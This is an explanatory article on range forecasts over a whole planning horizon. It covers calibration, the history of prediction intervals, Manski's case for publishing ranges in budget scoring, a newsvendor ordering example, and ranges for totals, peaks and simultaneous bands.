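# Range forecasts over a whole horizon for policy decisions

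## What a range forecast over a whole horizon is

A forecast is an estimate of something nobody can observe yet, such as next month's rainfall or the number of patients a hospital will admit in January. A point forecast is a single predicted value. A range forecast gives a lower and an upper value, ideally with a stated probability that the outcome will fall between them. Statisticians also call it an interval forecast or a prediction interval. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a long survey of the field, also lists percentiles and complete probability distributions as forms a forecast can take.

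Many public forecasts give one range for a whole period. Before the 2026 Atlantic hurricane season, the US weather and ocean agency NOAA (2026) forecast 8 to 14 named storms between June and November, with 70% confidence. FEWS NET, the famine early-warning network that the US government set up, publishes ranges for the number of people who will need food aid at the worst point of the year.

### Four weeks of hospital admissions

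Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many flu patients one region's hospitals will admit over the next four weeks. The region and its numbers are fictional.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 100 | 120 | 130 | 110 | 460 | – |
| 5% quantile | 85 | 95 | 95 | 70 | 370 | – |
| 95% quantile | 115 | 145 | 165 | 150 | 550 | – |
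| Path A | 90 | 105 | 100 | 80 | 375 | 105 |
| Path B | 95 | 125 | 160 | 110 | 490 | 160 |
| Path C | 115 | 130 | 130 | 140 | 515 | 140 |

The horizon is the whole period that the forecast covers, here four weeks. (Many statisticians use the word for the distance to a single date, so that week 3 has a horizon of three.)

A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability. The 95% quantile for week 3 is 165 admissions, so the ministry's forecasters see one chance in twenty of a higher number. The range from the 5% to the 95% quantile holds 90% of the probability, so its stated level is 90%. The forecasters gave each week a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and assumed a correlation of 0.5 between any two weeks, which means that weeks tend to run high or low together. The range for the total depends on that correlation and is rounded to the nearest ten.

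A path is one possible course of admissions through all four weeks. The table shows three of the many paths that forecasters would normally simulate. Averaged week by week, the three give the point forecasts in the top row, but none looks much like that row. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) explains that averaging smooths away the ups and downs of any real course, so a line through the point forecasts shows a central tendency that an actual season may not follow.

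A horizon aggregate is one number that summarizes the whole period, such as its total, peak or lowest point. The three paths peak in different weeks, at 105, 160 and 140, so their average peak is 135. The highest weekly point forecast, which is the paths' average for that week, is only 130. The average peak can never be lower than the highest weekly average, and it is usually higher.

Weekly ranges do not add up to the range for the total either. The four lower ends add up to 345 and the four upper ends to 575, a wider span than the 370 to 550 for the total, because four very bad weeks in a row are less likely than one. How much less likely depends on how closely the weeks move together, and weekly ranges contain no information about that. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove more generally that infinitely many ways of linking the steps fit the same forecasts for each step but give different answers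 about the whole period.

Some forecasters predict such aggregates directly. A question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *What will 2026/27 peak hospitalization rates be for these illnesses*, is about the highest weekly number of new admissions per 100,000 people in the season for flu, COVID-19 and the respiratory virus RSV. On a longer timescale, *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) contains ranges for the time-aggregated values of eight macroeconomic indicators over several decades.

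### Three ranges that go by the same name

A minister who asks for "the minimum and the maximum" could receive any of three quite different ranges. For the four-week total, these might be 370 to 550, 430 to 495, or 0 to 800.

The range 370 to 550 runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile of a forecast distribution. Calling 550 a maximum is misleading, because the forecasters expect a higher total one time in twenty. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about nine in ten such ranges will contain the outcome, and the misses will split about evenly between totals above and below the range.

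The range 430 to 495 comes from five modelling teams, whose point forecasts for the total are 430, 445, 460, 470 and 495. It measures how far the teams disagree and has no stated probability of containing the outcome. Even in the most favourable case, where the five forecasts are random draws from the same distribution as the outcome, the range would contain the outcome only four times in six, because the outcome is equally likely to fall below the lowest draw, above the highest, or in any of the four gaps between neighbours. With *n* draws the chance is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so it takes nineteen draws to reach 90%.

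Point forecasts are usually worse than random draws for this purpose, because each team reports the middle of the range it expects, and those middle values cluster together. Under the distribution in the table, the total falls between 430 and 495 only about 44% of the time. It exceeds 495 about one time in four, so a ministry that treated 495 as the worst case would run short of beds fairly often.

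Agreement among models can also reflect a shared mistake. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998), a handbook chapter, describes David Draper's examination of ten econometric models that used data up to 1980 to forecast the oil price in 1990. The models often gave very different forecasts, each with its own interval, and none of the ten intervals contained the actual price.

An agency can instead merge its models into one forecast distribution and publish a range from that, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) does for flu. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combines 53 forecasts from 43 modelling groups. As of 2 December 2026, the combined forecast put national admissions in the week ending 19 December at 14,200 to 53,300. CDC's summary sentence describes that range as "likely" but gives no percentage, so a reader cannot tell from it how often admissions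 should fall outside the range.

The range 0 to 800 is a hard bound. It assumes that the region's hospitals can admit at most 200 flu patients a week. If that assumption holds, a total above 800 is impossible, a guarantee no quantile can give. But the bound doesn't show where between 0 and 800 the total will land, and it no longer holds if the ministry opens a field hospital. It also limits only admissions. A thousand people might need a bed while the recorded total stays at 800, so a planner has to check that the bounded quantity is the one that matters.

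### Calibration and sharpness

Forecasters are calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For ranges, the check is coverage, the share of past ranges that contained the outcome. About nine in ten 90% ranges should contain it, so one total outside its range is very little evidence of poor calibration. Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are.

A calibrated range forecast can still be useless. A range from zero to infinity contains every possible total, but it doesn't help the ministry choose between hiring no extra nurses and hiring a thousand. A range of exactly 460 is as sharp as possible, but almost always wrong. A forecaster who gave the infinite range nine times out of ten and a single absurd number the tenth time would achieve exactly the 90% coverage expected of a 90% range.

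The usual solution is a rule from *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007), which is to make the forecasts as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so anyone can measure it on the day they are made, but checking calibration means comparing forecasts with outcomes, which requires a record of both.

The paper supports the rule with a simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An "ideal" forecaster sees μ each time and forecasts the distribution the outcome is drawn from. A "climatological" forecaster, named after the practice of predicting from long-run weather records, never sees μ and issues the same distribution every round, with mean 0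 and variance 2. Both forecasters are right about their own uncertainty, and the 90% ranges of both contain the outcome nine times in ten. The climatological forecaster's ranges are wider, at about 4.7 units compared with 3.3 for the ideal forecaster, because they are made without knowing μ.

A standard calibration check could not distinguish these two forecasters. It also passed a third whose forecasts were all biased, because the biases cancelled over the long run. The comparison also has to account for the width of the ranges. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, a conference abstract by Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, uses the climatological forecast as the baseline and calls a method sharp if its ranges are shorter on average than those from such naive forecasts. For the hospitals, the naive range would come from the admissions of past winters.

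### From early prediction intervals to Chatfield

In *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020) trace one line of the underlying idea to a 1774 memoir in which Laplace derived the probabilities of future results in yes-or-no trials from past ones. The other line starts in 1935, when Ronald Fisher published an interval for the next observation from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread.

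Fisher's recipe still fits on an index card, and *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives it in three steps. Take five quiet weeks from an earlier year, with 90, 110, 100, 95 and 105 admissions. First compute the average, 100, and the sample standard deviation, about 7.9. Then look up the t-distribution, a table of multipliers that allows for the small number of observations; for five observations and a 95% range the multiplier is 2.78. Finally, go up and down from the average by

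2.78 × 7.9 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 24,

which gives a range of 76 to 124 for the next week. Under the square root, the 1 stands for the next week's own variation and the 1/5 for the error in an average of only five weeks.

Dropping the 1 gives the confidence interval for the long-run average, which here runs from 90 to 110. More data would shrink that interval towards zero width, but the range for next week would never shrink below the natural variation between weeks. People still confuse the two, which makes forecasts look far more precise than they are. The term "prediction interval" arose to distinguish them. According to Tian and colleagues, it seems to have first appeared in a 1953 article by Frank Proschan, who observed that "confidence interval" generally refers to fixed properties of a population. From the late 1960s, engineering and applied statistics journals published many methods for particular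 prediction problems.

Fisher's formula treats the weeks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Epidemics, sales and prices don't fit that assumption, because a high week tends to follow a high week and the whole pattern can shift. Methods for such series accumulated piecemeal. *Calculating Interval Forecasts* (Chatfield, 1993) compared them and warned against several "approximate" formulas then in circulation. The 1998 chapter argued for using intervals in the first place, because a point forecast gives no guidance about its own accuracy. A sales manager may want a single target figure, but still has to weigh the risk of unsold stock against the risk of lost customers when deciding how much to make. Chatfield argued that a range lets users assess the uncertainty, prepare different strategies for different outcomes, compare forecasting methods more thoroughly and explore scenarios.

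The main objection to range forecasts is that the ranges are often wrong, and Chatfield conceded most of it. Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence intervals*, had tested intervals on the 1,001 series of a well-known forecasting competition. About the expected share of observations fell outside the intervals on the data used to fit the models, but the share was much higher on genuine forecasts for the great majority of series and methods. Chatfield attributed this partly to errors that do not follow a bell curve, sudden changes such as the 1973 oil crisis, and the habit of searching for the best-fitting model and then calculating as if it were known to be true. In the oil-price case, a single chosen model accounted for only about 20% of the total uncertainty.

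Newer methods still have this problem. In the tests of *Training-Free Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting with Conformal Seasonal Pools* (2026), 95% ranges from DeepNPTS, a neural-network forecaster, contained the outcome only 66% of the time. The misses also came in clusters, and in the worst tenth of the forecast periods the range missed at every step. This is much worse for anyone planning over a whole horizon than the average suggests, because they can survive a stray bad week but may not survive a whole period outside the range.

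Wider ranges contain the outcome more often but are less useful. Chatfield admitted that realistic 95% intervals can become "embarassingly wide" [sic], good for little except showing how uncertain the future is. The economist Clive Granger had proposed narrower 50% ranges, which are less sensitive to rare extremes. Chatfield disliked a range that misses half the time, and settled on 90% or perhaps 80%. For the hospital total, a 50% range would run from about 420 to 500, against 370 to 550 at 90%. Both ranges describe the same forecast, and choosing between them is a judgement about how often the ministry can accept a total outside the range.

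Chatfield did not think a narrower range was necessarily better. In one example, two models plausibly fitted the same past data, but one gave much wider intervals, and these were more realistic. Chatfield advised forecasters to compute intervals routinely, state the assumptions behind them and never trust them blindly. According to *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022), most economic point forecasts still appear without any numerical measure of uncertainty, and forecasting institutions often give only a verbal disclaimer.

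## When a range serves a decision better than a single number

In March 2010, the US Congress was close to passing the health care law now commonly called Obamacare, and its members wanted to know how the law would affect the federal deficit. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the cost of nearly every bill a full committee approves, told them it would reduce deficits by $138 billion from 2010 to 2019. The 25-page letter from the CBO's director, Douglas Elmendorf, gave no range around that total and did not explain how the office had reached it.

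The economist Charles Manski used this letter as a leading example in *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), where "incredible" has its literal meaning of "not believable." Analysts predict by combining data with assumptions, and with weak assumptions the data usually narrow the answer only to a range. Adding assumptions can shrink the range to a point, but each one gives readers another reason to doubt the result. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

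Manski and Daniel Nagin studied young offenders in Utah. With no assumptions about how judges choose sentences, the data supported only weak conclusions about whether confinement leads to more reoffending than treatment in the community. If judges always pick the sentence that minimizes reoffending, the results suggested that confining every offender would increase reoffending. If judges confine only the offenders they consider higher risk, the results suggested that it would reduce reoffending. An analyst who published a single figure based on one of these assumptions would have hidden that the answer depended on which one they chose.

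Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the same budget office, reworked the calculation for the health care law with different assumptions and concluded that the law would raise deficits by $562 billion. His figure and the original are $700 billion apart, and neither came with a range. Manski calls such pairs "dueling certitudes". In the 1990s, one research institute estimated that cutting US cocaine consumption by 1% through action in the source countries would cost $783 million, while another estimated a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The head of the White House drug office cited the first study in favour of treatment programmes, and a House subcommittee chairman cited the second in favour of intercepting shipments. A National Research Council committee that Manski chaired concluded that neither study was a persuasive basis for policy.

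Elmendorf's letter gave a range only for the second decade, when the law would reduce deficits by "a broad range between one-quarter percent and one-half percent" of GDP. Longer forecasts are usually less certain, but as Manski points out, the first decade is uncertain too.

Manski proposes a modest remedy in which CBO would calculate a low score and a high score for each bill and publish both. If the budget rules need one figure, a convention would set where in the range it falls. In 2011 he described the two scores as the results of a sensitivity analysis, in which analysts redo the calculation under other plausible assumptions. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018), they could instead be the 10% and 90% quantiles of the distribution of possible outcomes. Only the quantile version would state the probability, 80%, that the outcome falls within the range.

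### Why analysts give one number

The best-known reason for giving one number comes from a story that Manski admits may be apocryphal. An economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a likely range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski at a 1988 conference, "You can't give the client a bound. The client needs a point." Holtz-Eakin told Manski that Congress would be highly displeased to receive ranges.

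In reply to the claim that people cannot cope with ranges, Manski says that most people give sensible probabilities when survey researchers ask for them, and that policymakers are unlikely to be less capable than the public. His 2018 paper adds that psychologists treat intolerance of uncertainty as part of generalized anxiety disorder, which affects at most 4–7% of people at some point in their lives. These points answer the claim well, but they are weaker evidence that people will read a range correctly, which experiments have to test.

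A single number also makes decisions simpler, because choosing the best action for one assumed future takes much less work than weighing many. Manski objects that anyone who treats one future as certain will never spread money across two investments or pay for better information, because they see no risk to hedge against and nothing to learn. A similar objection applies to the argument that a shared number helps people coordinate, because a society that acts as if it already knows the answer has no reason to fund research on the question.

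Some of Manski's critics point out that Congress is a group of rivals, and that better information can lead to worse results for everyone in a game between rivals. Manski agrees that this is a reason not to assume ranges would improve legislation, but he also sees nothing in game theory that favours the present practice of giving a single number.

*Communicating Uncertainty in Budgetary and Economic Estimates* (Elmendorf, 2014), a set of slides from the director who signed the 2010 letter, raises a more practical objection. Most of CBO's models do not readily produce measures of uncertainty, and working them out takes time. Ranges can also confuse the debate, because people tend to cite the end they prefer. A single official number doesn't prevent this, since Holtz-Eakin used a different one, but a published range would give both ends the agency's authority. Manski does not address this problem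 in his replies.

### The budget office's practice by 2026

CBO has moved towards Manski's position in how it discusses uncertainty, but much less in the estimates it publishes. The primer *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025), on which Manski commented in draft, still describes a cost estimate as a specific amount "rather than a range". It lists six sources of uncertainty, such as vague legislation and thin data. In one example, a 2019 bill clarified that the Indian Health Service must treat Native Americans in certain detention centres wherever they live. The Service thought the bill could require it to provide significantly more care. CBO thought the bill cleared up a confusion that affected few people, and estimated no significant cost. CBO could have used the two readings to produce a low and a high estimate with little extra work, but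 the official estimate reflected only one.

Individual estimates now often identify which of their parts are most uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's (CBO's) 2023 estimate for H.R. 542, a veterans' bill, lists the number of veterans who would join a care programme for the elderly under "areas of significant uncertainty". In its April 2026 transparency report, the CBO (2026) repeats that its estimates reflect the middle of a range of outcomes and promises to discuss sources of uncertainty in its publications and, where applicable, in cost estimates.

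The Congressional Budget Office does publish ranges for other things. In 2005 it put a 90% range around its budget projections, based on the errors in 23 earlier ones. Its 2014 report on raising the minimum wage to $10.10, which Elmendorf cites, gave a central estimate of 500,000 fewer jobs and a likely range from a very slight decrease to a loss of one million. In an October 2025 letter, it estimated that the government shutdown would permanently cost the economy between $7 billion and $14 billion. The letter compared shutdowns of four, six and eight weeks, so this range mainly shows how the loss depends on the shutdown's length.

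The office may soon make an exception for legislation. In January, it told Representative Buddy Carter in *Answers to Questions for the Record* (2026) that it expected to provide "a range of the bill's estimated effects" for a bill on Medicare drug payments by late spring. That is close to what Manski asked for, though only for a preliminary analysis of one bill.

Ranges are also harder to check for bills than for budgets. Anyone can compare the published 2024 deficit with the forecast, and CBO makes this kind of comparison every year. A bill's score is the difference between spending with the law and spending without it, and once Congress passes the law, nobody can observe spending without it. So for many bills, no one could check how often the true figure fell between Manski's high and low scores. The ranges would rest on the analysts' judgement, but so do the single numbers.

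### Ordering stock for a whole season

Manski would like to believe that Congress would decide better with ranges, but he doesn't claim to have shown it. The benefit is easier to see in a small decision with simple costs.

A shop orders next year's calendars once, before the season starts. Each costs $1 and sells for $5, and leftover calendars are worthless. The shop therefore loses $4 of profit for each calendar it is short and $1 for each one left over. Total demand over the season is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one.

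Consider whether to order one more calendar. It earns $4 if a customer turns up for it and loses $1 if nobody does. If *p* is the probability that a customer turns up, the calendar is worth ordering as long as 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means as long as *p* is above 20%. The shop should stop at the quantity that demand exceeds one time in five. This is the 80% quantile, about 1,168. For other costs, the quantile to order is

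cost of a unit short ÷ (cost of a unit short + cost of a unit left over).

The number of calendars left over equals the order minus demand, plus any shortage, so the shop's expected cost is $1 for each calendar ordered above 1,000 plus $5 for each calendar of average shortage. Ordering 1,000 leaves an average shortage of 79.8 and costs about $399. Ordering 1,168 reduces the average shortage to 22.3 and costs 168 + 112 = $280. Ordering the point forecast of 1,000 therefore costs 42% more than necessary, even though the forecast of the mean is exactly right.

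A shop that knows only the number 1,000 can work out that it should order more, but not how much more. Suppose instead that it has the 90% range, 671 to 1,329, and knows nothing about the probabilities inside it. It can then use minimax regret, a rule from decision theory that Manski sets out formally. The regret of an action is how much worse it turns out than the best action would have been, given what happened. The rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

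For the shop, the best action in hindsight is to order exactly what customers want, so regret is simply the cost of the shortage or surplus. If the order is *q*, the two worst cases are demand at the top of the range, with a regret of 4 × (1,329 − *q*), and demand at the bottom, with a regret of *q* − 671. A larger order reduces the regret at the top and increases it at the bottom, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal:

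4 × (1,329 − *q*) = *q* − 671

*q* = (4 × 1,329 + 1 × 671) ÷ 5 ≈ 1,197.

As long as demand stays inside the range, the regret from this order is at most about $526, compared with up to $1,316 for an order of 1,000. This order's expected cost under the true distribution is about $283, which is $3 more than the best possible.

| Order | Reason for choosing it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 671 | Lower end of the 90% range | $1,337 |
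| 1,000 | Point forecast | $399 |
| 1,081 | Minimax regret with the 50% range | $310 |
| 1,168 | 80% quantile, the best order | $280 |
| 1,197 | Minimax regret with the 90% range | $283 |
| 1,309 | Minimax regret with the 99% range | $335 |
| 1,329 | Upper end of the 90% range | $350 |

Even the crude choice of ordering the top of the range costs less than ordering the mean. The maximin rule, another cautious approach that Manski describes alongside minimax regret, does very badly here. It chooses the action whose worst possible result is best. The shop's profit is lowest when demand is 671, so the rule leads it to order exactly 671. This protects the shop against waste but leaves it short in 19 seasons out of 20.

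The small gap between $283 and $280 is partly luck. Minimax regret always puts the order four-fifths of the way up the range, which is the best order if every value inside the range is equally likely and nothing outside it can happen. For a bell curve, the result depends on the range's stated level. An 84% range gives almost exactly the best order, but a 50% range gives an order that is too small and a 99% range one that is too large, even though all three ranges are perfectly calibrated. A shop that knows the level and is willing to assume a bell curve can do better than minimax regret by calculating the mean and standard deviation from any of these ranges and ordering 1,168.

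A miscalibrated range can even lead to a better decision than a calibrated one. Suppose an overconfident forecaster calls 836 to 1,164 a 90% range, when it contains demand only 59% of the time. Minimax regret then leads to an order of about 1,099, with an expected cost of $299, compared with $335 for the calibrated 99% range. The narrow range is still a bad forecast, and a shop that relied on it to limit its worst loss would often lose more than it planned for. But it does less harm for this one order because its width is roughly right, while the calibrated range is too wide.

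### Where one number is enough, and where a range is too little

If each calendar short and each calendar left over costs $1, the best order is the 50% quantile, or median, here 1,000. Minimax regret gives the midpoint of the range, also 1,000, so the range adds nothing to the decision. The single number must be the median, though, which can differ from the average. For a rail safety bill, the Congressional Budget Office put the average cost of responding to a hazardous spill at about $230,000, but expected most spills to cost less. A town that minds budgeting too much and too little equally should set aside less than that average for one spill.

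One number would also be enough for the first shop if the forecaster knew its costs and told it to order 1,168. But public forecasts rarely have just one user. A shop that pays $4 for each calendar and sells it for $5 has the opposite costs, and should order only about 832. Both shops can use the same range to decide how many calendars to order, but no single number would suit both.

A single number can also be enough when the stakes are small. The 90% range saves the first shop about $116 a season, but it would save a shop one-hundredth the size only about a dollar, less than it would cost to ask for the range. Manski shows how to calculate in advance the most that considering other futures could gain. Suppose every result is scored from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and one future is 95% likely. In that future, the best action scores 0.9 and the next best 0.8. Switching away from the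 best action loses 95% × 0.1 = 0.095 and could gain at most 5% × 1 = 0.05 across all the other futures, so it is safe to plan for the likely future alone. If that future is only 60% likely, switching loses 0.06 and could gain up to 0.40, so considering the other futures could gain as much as 0.34.

Some laws require a single figure. The United States divides seats in the House of Representatives according to each state's population, and Manski accepts that this requires one estimate per state, even though the estimates contain errors. Budget enforcement also requires single figures, which is the reason the Congressional Budget Office gave the House Budget Committee in 2018 for producing specific dollar amounts. But the need for an official figure is no reason to withhold the range around it. The 1974 Budget Act calls for "an estimate of the costs", and on Manski's reading it does not forbid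 measures of uncertainty. British agencies already have to submit a lower bound, an upper bound and a central estimate of the costs and benefits of each bill they send to Parliament.

A range is not enough when a decision depends on the probability of crossing a threshold. Suppose the shop has to hire an extra assistant if demand will pass 1,200. Under the bell curve, the chance of that is about 16%. With only the 90% range, which has 5% of the probability beyond each end, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, because the range doesn't show how the other 90% is distributed inside it. A manager who would hire at a 10% chance cannot decide from that. The manager needs the probability, to compare with the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of acting early divided by the loss that acting would avoid.

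A range is also a poor fit when only two outcomes are possible. When the government formally proposes a regulation, the Congressional Budget Office typically includes half of the regulation's estimated effect in its baseline, the projection of the budget under current law. A rule that would cost $10 billion appears as $5 billion, which will be wrong whether or not the rule takes effect as proposed. A range of zero to $10 billion would include both possible outcomes but also many impossible ones, and a planner would still need to know how likely the rule is to take effect.

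The health care vote was partly a case of this kind. A range from Elmendorf's estimate of a $138 billion deficit reduction to Holtz-Eakin's estimate of a $562 billion increase could have alerted a member of Congress who would support the law only if it reduced the deficit that it might do the opposite. The range would not have shown how likely either outcome was.

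## Choosing the quantity: total, peak or every step

The calendar shop needed a range for total demand over the season, because a calendar that nobody buys in November can still sell in December. But a ministry planning hospital beds needs a range for demand in the busiest week, because spare beds in week 1 don't add capacity in week 3.

A quick way to choose the quantity is to ask whether what goes unused in one period can be used in the next. Money, vaccine doses and grain carry over, so budgets and stocks need a range for the total. Capacity decisions need a range for the peak, because unused beds and nurses' shifts can't be saved for later. The peak is also the quantity FEWS NET forecasts for food aid. For a promise with a deadline, such as cutting a waiting list to 5,000 by December, only the final value matters. Some final values are also totals, such as the number of people vaccinated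 by December, which is the sum of every week's vaccinations.

Other decisions fail if any single step goes wrong. Perez-Diaz and colleagues give the example of dam managers who schedule a week's water releases and need forecast limits for the river's flow that hold on all seven days. The managers need a simultaneous band, which is a set of ranges, one for each step, that contains the whole path with the stated probability.

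### Adding up weekly ranges

Adding the ends of the weekly flu ranges did not give the range for the total, and an example with rounder numbers shows how large the gap can get. Suppose a region's forecast for each of four weeks is a normal distribution with a mean of 100 admissions and a standard deviation of 20. The 90% range for each week is 100 ± 1.645 × 20, or 67 to 133. Adding the four lower ends and the four upper ends gives 268 to 532 for the total, or 400 ± 132.

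The average total really is 400, because averages add up however the weeks are related. Widths do not. If *n* weeks each have standard deviation σ, and any two of them have correlation ρ, then

standard deviation of the total = σ × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ).

If the weeks are independent (ρ = 0), the standard deviation of the total is 20 × √4 = 40 and its 90% range is 400 ± 66. If every pair of weeks has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 20 × √10 ≈ 63 and the range is 400 ± 104. Adding the endpoints of the weekly ranges gives 400 ± 132, which is correct only if the weeks are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), so that a bad first week guarantees three more equally bad ones.

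If the weeks are independent, a budget officer who adds the endpoints of the weekly 90% ranges gets a range that contains the total 99.9% of the time, and sets aside money for 532 patients when 466 would have been enough at the 90% level. Wrongly assuming independence is more dangerous. If the true correlation between weeks is 0.5, the range of 400 ± 66 contains the total only about 70% of the time.

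The width of the range for the total also depends on the correlations between weeks further apart. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 for neighbouring weeks, 0.25 for weeks two apart and 0.125 for weeks three apart, a fading pattern that is common when a shock wears off. The range for the total is then 400 ± 94, compared with ± 104 when the correlation is 0.5 for every pair of weeks. Correlations can also be negative, for example when hospitals report some of one week's patients in the next, which makes the range for the total narrower than for independent weeks.

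When supplies arrive in batches, more than one total can matter. Suppose the ministry buys 500 courses of an antiviral drug, one for each patient, and patient numbers in any two weeks have a correlation of 0.5. The four-week total exceeds 500 about 6% of the time. But if half the courses arrive only at the start of week 3, the first 250 run out before then about 7% of the time. The ministry therefore needs a range for the first two weeks as well as for all four.

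### The range for the peak

The four-week peak stays below 133 only if every week does. Each week has a 95% chance of staying below 133, so if the weeks are independent, the peak stays below 133 with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A hospital that treats the weekly upper limit of 133 as its worst case therefore has too few beds in nearly one month out of five, even though each week's range is perfectly calibrated.

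The upper end of the peak's 90% range is the number of admissions that any one week stays below with probability *p*, where *p*⁴ = 0.95. That makes *p* about 98.7%, which corresponds to 2.23 standard deviations above the mean, or 145 admissions. Solving *p*⁴ = 0.05 in the same way gives a lower end of 99. The peak therefore has a 90% range of 99 to 145 and an average of about 121, even though the forecast for each week is 100.

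The gap grows with the horizon. Over 26 independent weeks like these, the peak's 90% range would be 125 to 158, and the peak would exceed 133 in about three out of four seasons.

Correlation makes a very high total more likely, because bad weeks come together, but it makes a very high peak slightly less likely, because four weeks that move together offer fewer separate chances of an extreme one. At a correlation of 0.5 the upper end of the peak's range falls from 145 to 143, and at a correlation of 1 it falls to 133, because all four weeks are then the same. A cautious planner therefore cannot assume the same correlation for both quantities. Assuming strong correlation is cautious for a drug budget, which depends on the total, but it risks leaving too few beds for the peak.

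The peak also depends on the length of the step. A week with 140 admissions averages 20 a day but may include a Monday with 35, and an emergency department cannot foresee that Monday from a range for the highest weekly total.

### A band that holds in every week

If the four weeks are independent, the chance that all four 90% ranges contain their outcomes, called the joint coverage, is 0.9⁴, or 66%. With a correlation of 0.5 between weeks, it rises to about 71%, because misses tend to happen together. Over 52 independent weeks it would be 0.4%, so a year without a miss would be strong evidence that the ranges were too wide.

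The oldest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a miss equally among the steps. For a 90% band over four weeks, each week gets a quarter of the 10%, so the forecaster gives each week a 97.5% range. The chance of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, so all four weeks fall within the band with probability at least 90%, however the weekly errors are correlated. In the example, each range widens from 100 ± 33 to 100 ± 45.

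Bonferroni makes the band wider than necessary when steps move together, because it counts misses in the four weeks as if they never coincided, even though most would. It also needs a lot of data when the forecaster builds ranges only from past errors and assumes nothing about the shape of their distribution. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026), which concerns the effects of a policy on individual units over time, proves that the band is infinitely wide unless the number of units is at least the number of steps divided by the permitted chance of a miss. A 90% band therefore needs at least 40 comparable cases for four weeks and 520 for 52 weeks.

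The alternative is to judge each path by its worst step. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe the procedure for a set of simulated paths:

1. Calculate the mean and standard deviation at each step across all the paths.
2. For each path, measure how many standard deviations it lies from the mean at each step, and keep only the largest of these distances. A path of 90, 125, 140 and 110 admissions has distances of 0.5, 1.25, 2 and 0.5, so it gets a score of 2.
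3. Sort the scores and find the number, *c*, that 90% of them do not exceed.
4. Set the band at the mean plus and minus *c* standard deviations at every step.

A simulated path that leaves the band counts as one miss, however many weeks it is outside, so correlation between weeks makes the band narrower. For four weeks, *c* is 2.23 if they are independent and 2.16 if their correlation is 0.5, only slightly below Bonferroni's 2.24. At a correlation of 0.9, *c* falls to about 1.93, which gives 100 ± 39 instead of Bonferroni's 100 ± 45.

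| Correlation between any two weeks | 90% range for the total | 90% range for the peak | Chance that all four weekly 90% ranges hold | 90% band for all four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 334 to 466 | 99 to 145 | 66% | 55 to 145 |
| 0.5 | 296 to 504 | 86 to 143 | 71% | 57 to 143 |
| 1 | 268 to 532 | 67 to 133 | 90% | 67 to 133 |

The upper edge of the band matches the upper end of the range for the peak, because a path goes above a flat band exactly when its peak does. A ministry that worries only about too many patients needs the 90% quantile of the peak, not a two-sided band, to have enough beds in all four weeks with 90% probability. That quantile is about 139 for independent weeks. A band is worth its extra width when both sides matter, as for the dam, or when the limits differ from step to step. Adding up the ends of the Bonferroni band gives a range of 400 ± 179 for the total,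 which is too wide.

Comparisons of methods can hide this choice of target. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) tested methods for putting 90% ranges around 12-month forecasts for more than 3,000 monthly sales series. One method used a Bonferroni correction, which raises each month's range to about 99.2% and makes it about 60% wider if errors follow a bell curve. It met the 90% target, but on a score that penalizes both width and misses, it did significantly worse than methods that calibrate each month separately. That score averages over single months, so a method designed to cover the whole year was bound to score worse. The paper measured joint coverage only for the Bonferroni method, so the results don't show how often the other methods' ranges covered all twelve months. If the months were independent, 90% monthly ranges would do so about 28%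 of the time.

Some methods don't use a band. In *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, He and Yang (2026) score a path by dividing the squared error at each step by the recent average for that step, then averaging the results across steps. Their region contains every future path whose score is low enough compared with past scores, with more weight on past occasions that resemble the present. For four independent weeks in the example, a 90% region of this type would include a path with one week at 150 and the rest at 100. It would exclude a path with all four weeks at 130, even though each week is inside its own 90% range.

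That makes the region a good check on whether a whole scenario is plausible, but a planner cannot read weekly limits from it. Limits wide enough to contain every path in the region would be 100 ± 56, which is wider than the Bonferroni limits. He and Yang also assume that the series behaves the same way over time, and a new virus or a change in admission rules would break that assumption.

### What weekly forecasts leave open

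This arithmetic needed a correlation, which weekly ranges leave out. Perez-Diaz and colleagues, who proved that forecasts for separate steps cannot settle questions about the whole period, also compare what four forms of forecast can do: point forecasts, quantile forecasts, parametric forecasts (a distribution, such as a normal curve, for each step) and trajectory ensembles (sets of simulated paths). A forecaster can calculate the other three forms from simulated paths, but building paths from separate steps requires an assumption from outside the forecast.

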